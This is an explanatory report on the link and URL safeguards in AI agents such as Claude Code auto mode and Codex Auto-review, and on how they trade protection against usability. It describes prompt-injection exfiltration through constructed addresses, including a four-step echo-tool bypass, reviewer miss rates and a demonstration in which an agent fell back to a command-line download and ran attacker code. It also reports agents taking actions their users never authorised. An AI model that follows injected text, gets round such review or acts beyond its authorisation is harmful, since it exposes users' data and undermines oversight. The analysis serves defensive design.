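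Google reserves confirmation prompts mostly for consequential steps. Chrome asks before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites, and before it signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to pause before it makes a purchase or sends a message. An unfamiliar site that isn't on the list doesn't need the user's approval if the model classifies it as relevant. Parker expected Google to adjust these controls to reduce unnecessary friction. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google still used a model to check proposed actions and still required human approval for high-stakes ones, such as financial transactions and mass emails.

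## Letting software decide instead of the user

Anthropic and OpenAI let software decide more in their coding agents than Google does in its browser. Both companies offer a mode in which a second model reviews actions that would otherwise trigger a confirmation prompt, so the user rarely has to answer one.

The argument for letting software decide is that people may approve actions without examining them when an agent asks hundreds of times a day. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Most of the actions were probably harmless, but Anthropic also thinks people stop paying close attention when there are too many prompts, which it calls approval fatigue.

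Some users get rid of the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that a sizable minority of the company's staff using Codex had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which covers almost any program the agent might write. They argue that the friction of constant approval itself harms security. If they are right, a software reviewer can be worth having even if it is worse than a careful person, because the realistic alternative is often no review.

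### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, here a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. As Anthropic explains in the current documentation, not every action reaches it. Leaving aside some exceptions, the order is:

1. Claude Code applies the user's saved rules, which can allow or refuse an action outright. In auto mode it ignores rules broad enough to let any program run.
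2. If no rule applies, it lets Claude read files and edit those in the working folder without review.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, such as shell commands and calls to outside services.

Anthropic lists web fetches among the actions the classifier reviews. But saved rules are checked first, so fetches from a domain the user has permanently approved should skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower second stage adds little delay.

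By default, Anthropic instructs the classifier to block sending sensitive data to outside servers and to allow web requests that only read. Exfiltration through a URL fits both descriptions, so the classifier has to check what the address contains and whether the user wanted it sent. Anthropic has also added a rule about links that Claude posts for others to open. The classifier blocks such a link if it leads to a public text-sharing or diagram service and the address itself holds the shared content, unless the user named that service.

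The classifier receives mainly the user's messages and Claude's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't use them to argue for a bad decision. It also removes the contents of pages Claude has read, so hostile text in them can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans those pages and warns Claude if something looks like prompt injection.

Without the pages, if Claude tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the job up or invented it. It presumably has the same trouble with a web address full of codes, which might have come from a page or from Claude. Anthropic's origin rule depends on where an address came from, so the classifier can't be a more flexible version of that rule. Instead, it judges whether the request fits what the user asked for.

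That should help with a hotel search, because the user's message contains the city and dates. It may help less with the search for cars nearby, because if the agent knows from memory that the user lives in London, the classifier may see a city that the user never mentioned in the conversation. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

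### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks, after which Claude may try again. The user can notice these blocks more easily than errors from Anthropic's web fetch tool, which go only to Claude.

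After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. These limits could matter to someone comparing hotels, because the classifier is likely to repeat a mistake on similar addresses. If it wrongly blocks one search on a booking site, it may well block the next two, which would pause auto mode.

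In an unattended run, there may be nobody to prompt. In March, Anthropic ended such a run when it reached the limit. Now only the action is blocked, and Claude continues with the rest of the task.

A user can also clear some blocks by telling Claude that the action is allowed. The message has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers that action only once. But by August 2026 Anthropic had put data exfiltration in a category that the classifier is designed never to approve. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or do it themselves. If the classifier mistook a harmless constructed address for a leak, explaining the mistake in the chat might not clear the block.

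### What the error rates mean for a harmless address

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which Claude overreached | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
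| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If harmless constructed addresses are like the other actions in the first set, the classifier would block about one in 250. Someone whose agent opened a hundred of them would have roughly a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, since Claude tends to find another route. But the sample came from Anthropic's own coding work and the company doesn't give a separate rate for web addresses, so the rate for hotel searches could be quite different.

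A block is also weak evidence that an address is harmful. At these rates, if one action in 10,000 were a leak, the classifier would block about 40 harmless actions for each leak it caught. The user should read a block much like OpenAI's "not verified" label, as a sign that the software couldn't confirm that the address was safe.

The 17 percent figure concerns actions that Claude took in an effort to help but that the user had not authorised. It amounts to about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. That mistake seems easy to make with web addresses. A user who asks for a nearby clinic has agreed to send a postcode, and the classifier might treat the request as consent to send the patient's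 name as well.

The synthetic leak attempts are more relevant to web addresses, because some of them put credentials in an address. Others uploaded data or pushed it to an outside code repository, and Anthropic doesn't report the types separately. The classifier's two stages together missed 57 of the 1,000 attempts, partly because the classifier was designed to let harmless actions through. The fast filter alone would have missed only 18, but it would have blocked about one harmless action in twelve.

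Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7 percent doesn't show that the classifier got worse after March.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, including in web browser tasks. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09 percent of attacks on average, so the classifier had very few left to block.

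### From preview to default

Auto mode began as an option for people who would otherwise have turned the prompts off. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview on the Team plan and recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By then the company also claimed that auto mode was safer than typical manual review, citing a study in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, though users and administrators can choose another mode.

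On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team. The evidence is thinner for these apps because the data Anthropic published in August is about Claude Code. Someone planning a holiday in a Claude app will probably have the agent open many search addresses and run few shell commands, if any. A classifier could be good at recognising destructive commands but mediocre at judging how much information a booking site needs.

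### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, where by default it can edit files in its workspace but can't reach the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it asks for permission. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times, so the number of stops fell by a factor of more than 200.

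Much of the reduction in interruptions comes from the sandbox, which settles the great majority of actions by a fixed rule. In its *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first by adding narrow exceptions for routine work.

The reviewing agent considers network requests that the sandbox has blocked and whether Codex may use its browser on a new website or domain. Browser reviews therefore seem to apply to the site rather than to each address. Once the reviewing agent has accepted a booking site, for example, Codex could presumably open many constructed addresses there without another review.

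OpenAI's reviewing agent sees relevant tool results as well as the user's messages, and it can look up missing context, so it has a better chance than Anthropic's classifier of finding out where an address came from. But hostile text in a tool result can also reach the reviewer. It's hard to say which approach works better for links, because neither company has published a test of links alone.

On synthetic cases, the reviewing agent caught 90.3 percent of overreaching actions. It caught 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. These figures look better than Anthropic's in March, but the companies used different test cases, and the overreaching actions in Anthropic's set were real. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83 percent of the time with Auto-review and 19.03 percent with full access.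 Auto-review apparently stopped a large share of the attacks that the model itself did not resist, though Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version.

Codex interrupts its work after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewing agent considers it again and can still refuse.

OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about making automatic review the default. In its desktop app, OpenAI recommends starting with manual approval for most tasks, and users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

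### Exact rules and probable judgements

The main objection to a classifier is that it gives only a probability, whereas a rule about addresses gives the same answer every time. The origin rule always refuses the `attacker.example` address with the user's email filled in, and the classifier probably would too. But an attacker can put the same text on pages that thousands of agents read, so a classifier that misses even a few percent of attempts would let the attacker steal data steadily. Everyone who uses the same classifier is also exposed to the same mistakes.

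The classifier does better than the origin rule on harmless addresses. The origin rule blocks every hotel search that Claude fills in itself, while the classifier might block one in 250. The classifier also reviews commands that could send data out, which the origin rule doesn't cover. Trębacz and colleagues accept that their system "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide guarantees.

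If a user tells Claude not to do something, the classifier treats that as a reason to block it. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. Deny rules apply in every mode, including auto mode. A company could use them to block particular sites and let the classifier judge the rest. A mistake by the classifier then couldn't open the blocked sites through the fetch tool.

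Anthropic still wants people to check some work themselves. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August it recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a live service runs on. It gives similar advice for its Chrome extension about money, important files and messages sent in the user's name.

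## What happens when an agent follows links it finds

Anthropic's origin rule and OpenAI's public-index rule are meant to stop agents from writing private data into addresses, but they also block some existing links, which an agent only has to copy. They often block different links, because the origin rule depends on where the agent found the address and the public-index rule depends on whether a crawler has found it on the open web.

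The table compares Claude's API, the interface developers use, with ChatGPT. Few people seem to have published dated reports of particular links failing, so the entries marked "probably" are inferred from the companies' rules. An unverified link either triggers a warning or makes the agent try another site.

| Link | Claude's API (origin rule) | ChatGPT (public-index rule) |
|---|---|---|
| In an article the agent has fetched | Opens | Opens if the crawler has seen it |
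| Only in code output or a connector's result | Refused | Opens if the crawler has seen it |
| To a page published minutes ago | Opens if the user or a permitted result supplied it | Probably unverified |
| Personal link in an email | Opens if the developer's own tool returned the email, refused if a connector did | Probably unverified |
| Long signed download link | Refused above 250 characters, and shorter ones probably sometimes | Probably unverified |
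| Forwards to another site | Probably opens if the first address is permitted | Probably unverified if the first address has a personal code |
| Missing from a shortened or JavaScript page | Probably refused until the user or a search supplies it | Opens if the agent learns the address elsewhere and the crawler has seen it |
| On a site that turns crawlers away | Refused if the site's rules exclude Claude | User has to confirm every link |

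### Links in pages the agent has read

Following a link from a press release to the full report is one of the simplest tasks an agent does on the web. Claude can do this through the API, because the addresses in a fetched page become permitted. By mid-July 2026 it could no longer do so in the Claude chat app, according to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Anthropic removed the ability because Paul had used it to extract data through a site whose links he controlled. The links Claude chose to follow revealed the data.

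When someone gives the app a press release, it can now open the full report only if a search finds it or the user copies the link into the chat. Search will probably find a well-known report, but it's less likely to find an appendix, a data file or a parish council's minutes, which people usually reach by clicking links. Anthropic's API documentation from November still lists fetched pages as a permitted source of links, so developers get the more useful but less protected version unless they switch that source off.

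ChatGPT can open the full report if the crawler has recorded its address, whichever page linked to it. Most links in a published article lead to other public pages, so this requirement should seldom cause trouble. But OpenAI checks the exact address, and newsletters often add a tag to a link to show the publisher where readers came from, as in `example.com/report?source=newsletter`. If the crawler has recorded only `example.com/report`, the tagged link would presumably be unverified, unless OpenAI removes such tags before comparing addresses.

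ChatGPT might get around this by removing the tag. If Claude did the same, it might turn a permitted address into a forbidden one, because the shorter address may never have appeared in the conversation. Failed fetches also count towards any limit the developer sets on fetches per turn, so a few refusals can leave Claude unable to finish the task.

### Connectors, code and email

If a company's internal handbook reaches Claude through a connector and links to a regulator's public guidance, Claude can't open the link. It has to search for the guidance or wait for the user to paste the address. Similarly, if Claude runs a program in Anthropic's code execution tool to pull 200 suppliers' web addresses out of a database, it can't open any of them until they also appear in a permitted source. ChatGPT's check doesn't depend on where a link came from, so ChatGPT should be able to open most of these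 pages.

ChatGPT does worse with personal links, such as an order-tracking page or an invitation, because a public index shouldn't contain the recipient's unique code. Infosecurity Magazine describes how Babo got around OpenAI's earlier rule with ready-made links in an email, which gave OpenAI a good reason to check emailed links against an index.

For a real order-tracking link, the warning is mostly a false alarm. The shop created the code and already knows which order it belongs to, so it learns little more than that somebody opened the unchanged link. A link in a stranger's email can also contain a personal code, and opening it would confirm that the recipient's email address is in use. Some personal links also do something when opened, such as accepting an invitation or using up a one-time login, so a pause before opening them is useful even if nobody is trying to steal data.

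Claude's ability to follow a link in an email depends on whether the email came through the developer's own software or a connector. Few users will know which method an app uses, so they may not understand why tracking a parcel works in one app and fails in another.

Signed download links cause problems under both rules. Such a link lets anyone who has it download a file, usually for a limited time, because the address contains a long code that proves permission. These addresses often exceed Anthropic's 250-character limit, and a shorter one may still fail because the code looks like a credential. If the user pastes the link into a message, it passes the credential check but is still subject to the length limit, so the user may have to download the file and attach it. Under OpenAI's rule, the link will almost certainly be unverified, and it could expire before the user answers the warning.

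### New pages and redirects

OpenAI's crawler takes time to find a new page, so someone asking about a software update or a train strike announced ten minutes ago may get a warning or an answer from another site. The company hasn't published how long the crawler usually takes. If Embrace The Red's account of typed addresses is right, the user can get around the delay by pasting the link into the chat.

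Claude can open a new page once it has seen the address in a permitted source, but the page that links there may be an old copy. Anthropic keeps copies of fetched pages and may return one instead of the current version. An old copy of a news site's front page won't link to the latest stories. *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, on the developer site of the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a case in which Claude insisted that Slack's documentation gave limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters. The live page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, and an old copy was the most likely explanation. Developers can request a fresh copy, though Anthropic advises doing this only when the user explicitly asks for current content or the source changes quickly.

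Redirects can make a public page look private. Many newsletters link to an intermediate address that contains a code for the individual reader and forwards them to the article. The crawler may have recorded the article, but it is unlikely to have recorded every reader's link, so ChatGPT would probably warn the user about a page that anyone can read. OpenAI doesn't explain how its check handles redirects.

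Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, notes that Claude Code needs a second call to follow a redirect to a different host. The delay is small, but if the user has to approve each new site, one link could produce two prompts.

Per-site approval can be irritating even without redirects. In *Web lookups now require authorization per site?*, a user of the AI code editor Cursor complained in early 2026 that an update had made each website need its own approval, when one approval used to cover all web fetches. The user found the change "pretty useless". An agent that follows references from one site to another would run into these prompts constantly.

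### Links the agent never sees

Developers can cap how much of a page Claude receives, and the API's tool cuts off the rest. The missing text may include the link the user wants, since references and downloads are often near the end. Even if Claude guessed the address correctly, the origin rule would presumably still block it. Menus can take up much of the text Claude does receive. In rhyannonjoy's tests of the API tool, reported in *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, Claude estimated that navigation took up the first 60 to 65 percent of one short page.

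JavaScript, the code that many sites run in the visitor's browser to build a page, causes a similar problem. In June 2026 Anthropic warned developers that the API's fetch tool didn't support sites built this way. The warning is gone from the November documentation, possibly because the tool has improved. In September, *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) found that Claude Code got only a heading and an empty page shell from the flight-search site Skyscanner, so it had no links to follow.

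Saxton's tests also suggest that limits against data theft account for only some of the links an agent can't open. Most failures happened before Claude received a page. Saxton had expected most of the trouble to come later, when Claude Code normally has a second model read the page and pass on an answer. Anthropic's own blocklist stopped requests to the BBC and Reddit, for reasons it hasn't published. CNN's server refused Claude's request but returned a normal page to an ordinary one. Booking.com came back blank, and a direct request to it returned a check for automated visitors. These were two days of informal tests of one product, but an agent would have had trouble with these sites even without the origin and public-index rules.

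A failed fetch can also lead an agent to try something riskier. Saxton recounts a demonstration by Rehberger, reported by The Register in August, in which Claude Code was supposed to summarise a website. When the fetch tool failed, Claude downloaded the page with a command-line program, and the page tricked it into running an attacker's code. In a few trials, the attack worked up to 80 percent of the time. The fetch tool would normally have kept the raw page away from the model that could run commands. A refusal is therefore safer if the agent can't reach the same page in a less protected way.

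### Sites that refuse cataloguing

Because of the public-index rule, OpenAI asks users to confirm every link on sites that refuse cataloguing. If the crawler stays away from a site, OpenAI has no independent record of its pages, so it can't distinguish the address of a ten-year-old article from one that ChatGPT has just made up.

The user then learns very little from the confirmation prompt. Someone who reads such a newspaper through ChatGPT could see the same prompt for every article, and would see it again if an attacker got ChatGPT to put private data in an address on that site.

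A publisher may refuse to let OpenAI catalogue its site for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting payment or control over its work. Its readers still see a dialog titled "Check this link is safe". This gives sites a reason to allow cataloguing, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

It's hard to say how many sites this affects. Sites usually state such wishes in `robots.txt`, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may request, though OpenAI's help page doesn't specify how a site has to ask. Saxton read the files of 35 mostly British sites and recorded their rules for Anthropic's bots:

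| Rule for Claude | Sites |
|---|---|
| Blocks the bot that fetches pages for users | 11 |
| Partly blocks that bot | 1 |
| Blocks only the bot that collects training data | 7 |
| Has a blanket rule for all bots | 4 |
| Has no rule naming Claude | 11 |
| Explicitly allows all three Claude bots | 1 |

The sample was hand-picked, and a site may have different rules for OpenAI. Still, the Guardian, the New York Times and CNN all block Anthropic's training, search and user-request bots, so some large news sites may also refuse OpenAI's cataloguing. The seven sites that block only the training bot might avoid the extra prompts if OpenAI counts only blocks on its search crawler.

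Some owners may not know that their site blocks AI agents. When Paul first asked Claude to visit his test site, the request failed, and he spent 15 minutes working out why. Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, had added a `robots.txt` file without his consent. Anthropic's API tool follows such files, so Claude may be unable to open the site at all. If OpenAI treats a similar file as a request not to index the site, ChatGPT's users would have to confirm every link there, and the owner might never find out.

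People can also take a warning as a judgement about the site. The OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that ChatGPT flagged links to the Republican fundraising platform WinRed as potentially unsafe but didn't flag similar links to the Democratic platform ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. An index that covered one platform better than the other could produce the same pattern without political intent, though OpenAI's explanation doesn't establish that this happened.

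Other users may assume that the software is broken. In *Unable to verify link message*, a post on Microsoft's user forum, ccadenasa (2025) reported a warning on any address opened from Copilot Chat and asked whether there was a problem, and the only reply suggested asking Copilot.

### A measured rate from a different rule

The closest thing to a measurement of how often such rules interrupt harmless work comes from INTACT, an experimental browsing agent. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) tested how often INTACT would need the user's permission if it asked only about parts of a page that came from third parties. It would have interrupted 112 of 1,091 harmless tasks, or about one in ten. In attacks on the same number of pages, 140 got past INTACT's planner, compared with 797 that succeeded against an agent that couldn't tell the site's own elements from the attacker's.

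INTACT's rule covers actions on page elements, not web addresses, so the one-in-ten figure doesn't apply to Anthropic's or OpenAI's rule. But it suggests that distinguishing more finely between links by who supplied them could keep prompts fairly rare. Anthropic's API rule doesn't make that distinction within a page. Once Claude has fetched an article, it may open a link that a stranger posted in the comments as freely as one the journalist put in the text.

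## What happens when an agent builds search, booking and API addresses

Many useful web addresses don't exist until somebody asks for them. For example, a travel site usually creates the address for a flight search between two airports on a given day when a person fills in the search form. An agent can often skip the form by writing the address itself. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules disrupt tasks like this more than they disrupt following links already on a page.

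### Twenty-four flight searches

Suppose a user can leave from Heathrow or Gatwick, would be happy with Lisbon, Porto or Faro, and could travel on any of four days in March. The user asks an agent for the cheapest flight. Two departure airports, three destinations and four dates make 24 combinations, so on a site with simple addresses the agent would open 24 pages like this one:

`flights.example/search?from=LHR&to=LIS&date=2027-03-12`

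The user supplied every fact in the address, and the site can't return results without them. The table shows roughly what would happen under each kind of limit, first on one site and then if the agent also checked two rival sites.

| Limit | One site, 24 addresses | Three sites, 72 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Origin rule | All 24 refused | All 72 refused |
| Prompt for each unverified address | Up to 24 prompts | Up to 72 prompts |
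| Prompt for each site | 1 prompt | 3 prompts |
| Software review | About a 9% chance of at least one false alarm | About a 25% chance |

Under the origin rule in Claude's API, Claude gets an error when it tries the first address it wrote, and it would get the same error for the other 23. A web search will probably find the site's general page about flights from London to Lisbon, but that page is unlikely to give the fare for March 12. If the user pastes in one of the 24 addresses, Claude can open it. Depending on how the site builds its pages, the results page may link to the days before and after, and Claude would then be allowed to open those links too.

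ChatGPT would probably have to ask the user about most of the addresses, because the crawler will rarely have recorded a search for one route on one day. There could be fewer than 24 prompts, since OpenAI sometimes tells the agent to try a different website instead. That is reasonable for a news story that several sites have covered, but much less useful here, because the crawler is just as unlikely to have recorded the search on any other booking site.

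With approval for the whole site, a fifth possible date would add six addresses but no more prompts.

The figures for software review use the one-in-250 rate from Anthropic's coding sessions and assume that errors are independent. If the classifier gives 24 nearly identical requests the same result, a false alarm is less likely than the table shows but would disrupt the whole comparison.

Blocking even one address can mislead the user. If the agent sees 23 of 24 fares, it can still name the cheapest of those, and the user may book it without knowing that a fare is missing.

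### A service that returns results in pages

Many web services return long lists a page at a time. Suppose a public register has 200 records that match a query and returns 20 per request. The agent needs ten requests, and the addresses may differ only in a number that marks where each page starts:

`api.example/records?topic=housing&offset=20`

Under the origin rule, the user has to supply the first address. If the service's reply includes the complete address of the next page, that address becomes permitted. Claude can then open it, find the address after that, and work through all ten pages. If the reply gives only the total and the current position, Claude can easily work out the next address but can't open it, so it gets only a tenth of the records.

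Claude may not be able to follow a "next" link even when a service provides one. Anthropic's tool gives Claude a page's content, its address and the time of the fetch, so Claude presumably wouldn't see a link in the headers, which are sent separately from the content. The tool also accepts only text, HTML and PDF, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether JSON, a format that many web services use, counts as text. Some services mark the reader's place with a long code that could push the address past the 250-character limit. Others put the link at the end of the reply, where a cap on length may cut it off. The developer may also cap the number of fetches. Some of Anthropic's examples set that cap at five per turn, and five pages would contain only 100 records.

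A user who knows the service can sometimes avoid this by supplying one address that returns all 200 records, if the service allows pages that large.

In the Claude chat app, the next link doesn't help, because the app no longer follows links in fetched pages.

The link doesn't help ChatGPT either, unless the crawler has recorded the same query. The user could face ten prompts, one for each page, or nine if an address typed into the chat counts as safe, as Embrace The Red suggests. If the user could approve the whole site, one prompt would cover all ten pages, and the agent wouldn't need the service to supply a next link.

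### Links that stopped working in 2024

The best record of harmless constructed addresses failing comes from complaints on OpenAI's developer forum in 2024. These were about links that ChatGPT displayed for people to click, not pages that an agent fetched, and they involved the older `url_safe` check. Many of the complaints came from people building custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions.

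In *Can not open generated hyperlinks in desktop browser*, a user described a small web application that made flashcards from questions and answers in its address. ChatGPT could write a set of cards on any topic and give the user a link to them. The link worked in the mobile app but wasn't clickable on the desktop site. The user found that `url_safe` rated the application's plain address as safe and the same address with flashcards as unsafe. The cards covered facts that weren't private, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for water, but software can't easily distinguish a quiz answer from a fact about the user.

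widztech (2024), in *GPTs's link creation issue*, had a link that worked until the GPT added a user ID, after which the address came out empty. This is closer to a real leak, since an ID can identify a person, although the builder evidently wanted it there.

Other examples appear in a thread called *Custom GPT Bug*. One user had told ChatGPT to end every answer with a link to a Google search, and those links were no longer clickable. ChatGPT could produce a working link if the user gave it the exact address it had just written. Another user relied on generated links to run database queries. A third had built a GPT that recommended books and linked to shops selling them, and complained that the GPT couldn't do half its job.

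Some of the failures probably had other causes. In the same thread, one user found that links to home pages worked but links to deeper public pages on the same sites didn't. Several people reported that links worked in the phone app but failed in the browser. In *Hyperlinks in Custom GPT not linking?*, a user reported the same difference in June 2024 and saw the safety check returning "false" for some links. It is therefore unclear from the thread how many links failed because of what ChatGPT had put in them.

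A reply that appears in two of the threads described some remaining problems as "known edge cases", including having the model construct a full address or fill in its details. The reply advised builders that "you should instead pass the full URL back in an Action response". An Action is a custom GPT's connection to an outside service. The reply probably came from Logan Kilpatrick, who then worked in developer relations at OpenAI, because the next poster in *How I Solved the GPT Image Display Glitch* addressed its author as @logankilpatrick. It dates from no later than February 6, 2024, when tlskillman (2024) answered in *Custom GPT Bug* that they had never used Actions and didn't understand the advice.

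Another builder understood it and found it too limiting, because it removed anything that the conversation might add to the address. That objection seems fair. The flashcards, for instance, were useful because ChatGPT wrote them during the chat. An Action could still have assembled the link, but the builder would have had to run a service just to join pieces of text.

People who weren't developers had fewer options. In the thread *Hyperlinks in CustomGPT not working*, somebody making a GPT to search job postings got links that showed as blue text but couldn't be clicked, and couldn't get ChatGPT to show the bare address either. Replies called this a security feature. One user asked why OpenAI didn't warn builders, which would have saved them a lot of time.

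A dead link is easier to get around than a refused fetch. One user recovered the missing addresses by copying the whole message into a text editor, so the check made the links less convenient but no safer for anyone who did the same.

### Ways around the limits

The simplest workaround is for the user to paste the address into a message. Claude can print the addresses for all 24 flight searches in its answer, and the user can copy the list into the next message. Claude is then allowed to open them all. This may also work in ChatGPT.

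This takes a few seconds, but it amounts to approving 24 requests at once with no warning about what they contain. If hostile text had led the model to add the user's email address to one of them, the user would have approved that too. It also doesn't work for a scheduled job.

A developer can instead follow the 2024 advice and write a tool that returns the complete address. For the flight search, the tool would take two airports and a date. Claude's API accepts addresses from the developer's own tools by default. Somebody has to write a tool like this for each site and fix it when the site changes its addresses.

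The forum user with the Google search links was trying something cruder, a dummy Action that would repeat whatever address ChatGPT gave it. Under an origin rule, a tool like that would undo most of the protection:

1. A hostile page tells the model to add the user's email address to `attacker.example/collect?data=`.
2. The model passes the completed address to the tool, which repeats it.
3. The address has now appeared in a tool's result, which is a permitted source.
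4. The model asks to open it, the software finds it in the conversation, and the attacker's server receives the email address.

The software cannot detect that the model wrote the address itself. Developers can also create this gap by accident, for instance with a search tool that displays the query above its results.

A tool that builds addresses for a single site is much safer if it's strict about what it accepts. It can fix the domain, take airport codes only from a list, and reject anything in the date field that isn't a date. The model then can't use the tool to reach `attacker.example` or to put an email address in the web address. A free-text field would let the model include other data, but only in requests to the booking site. With `url_sources`, the developer can also make this the only client tool whose results count as a source of addresses the agent may open.

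With a dedicated connector, the agent doesn't need an address. It asks the connector for flights from Heathrow to Lisbon on March 12, and the connector contacts the booking service and returns the fares. The service still receives the same information about the user. But somebody has to build the connector, and the booking service has to offer an interface it can use. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) point out in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* that ordinary web pages need no extra work from a shop, whereas such connectors need a public interface for programs.

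Connectors can also be too narrow. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. Agents with widely used open-source connectors completed 33 to 39 percent of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents that could write their own requests to the platforms' APIs (interfaces for programs) completed 73 to 79 percent. In one task, the agent with connectors found an iPad Pro in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead.

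Adding more tools to a connector didn't necessarily help. Agents with connectors completed fewer than one in five tasks on ServiceNow, which had 83 tools, but more than half on ERPNext, which had seven broader tools. A single tool that could make any API call closed most of the gap. Such a tool restores the model's freedom to write parameters, which the origin rule takes away, but the developer can confine it to one service that the user has chosen to connect.

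An agent that operates a browser, like the one in Chrome, can fill in the site's form instead of building an address. If the site is honest, the main drawback is that clicking takes more time and money.

### What agents gain from going direct

No study seems to have measured how much work the limits on addresses prevent. Researchers could measure this by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without a limit, then counting the failures, prompts and extra minutes. They have instead measured what agents gain from using direct addresses or APIs. Those gains give some idea of what a user loses when a limit forces the agent back to clicking, but they don't show how often the limits break tasks.

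*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of browsing and API use, tested agents built on GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites made to resemble real ones. An agent that could only browse completed 14.8 percent of the tasks, one that could only call APIs completed 29.2 percent, and one that could do both completed 38.9 percent. One task was to count a programmer's contributions to a project. The browsing agent scrolled through the list until it ran out of steps and wrongly answered zero, while the API agent got the answer with three lines of code.

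The benefit of using APIs depended heavily on what each site offered. On GitLab, which has a large, well-documented API, the success rate rose from 12.8 percent with browsing to 43.9 percent with the API. On the online shop's administration site, the API agent did slightly worse than the browsing agent. Song and colleagues examined 100 tasks and found that half were impossible through the APIs alone.

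Newer models are much better at browsing, so the main advantage of API requests is now their lower cost. In tests by Bechard and colleagues, the success rates of browsing agents and agents that wrote API requests were within about a point for three of the four models. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the browsing agent cost an average of $3.29 per task and the API agent $0.56. The difference was especially clear when agents had to filter a list of records. An agent with access to both methods took 30 to 50 browser actions to work through the filter menus and often ran out of turns, while the API agent wrote the filter into an address and needed only a few calls.

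A strict origin rule on every request would badly affect these API agents. In the ServiceNow runs with Sonnet, 97.3 percent of the agent's tool calls were `curl` commands, which request an address from the command line. Requiring approval for each site instead would affect them much less, since all those requests went to the same platform.

Steiner and colleagues found a larger speed difference in shopping. They built four simulated shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a graphics card. Browsing agents took an average of 291 seconds per task, compared with 50 to 62 seconds for agents that used connectors or an index of saved pages. The browsing agents were also less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.67 compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for the others. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent misses correct products or returns wrong ones.

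The agent with saved pages did best on average, even though its searches sent nothing to the shops. This suggests that an agent can sometimes do good research without building any live addresses, as ChatGPT has to in Lockdown Mode. But the shops were simulated, and their prices presumably didn't change while the agents worked. Saved pages would do much worse on the 24 flight searches, because fares change constantly.

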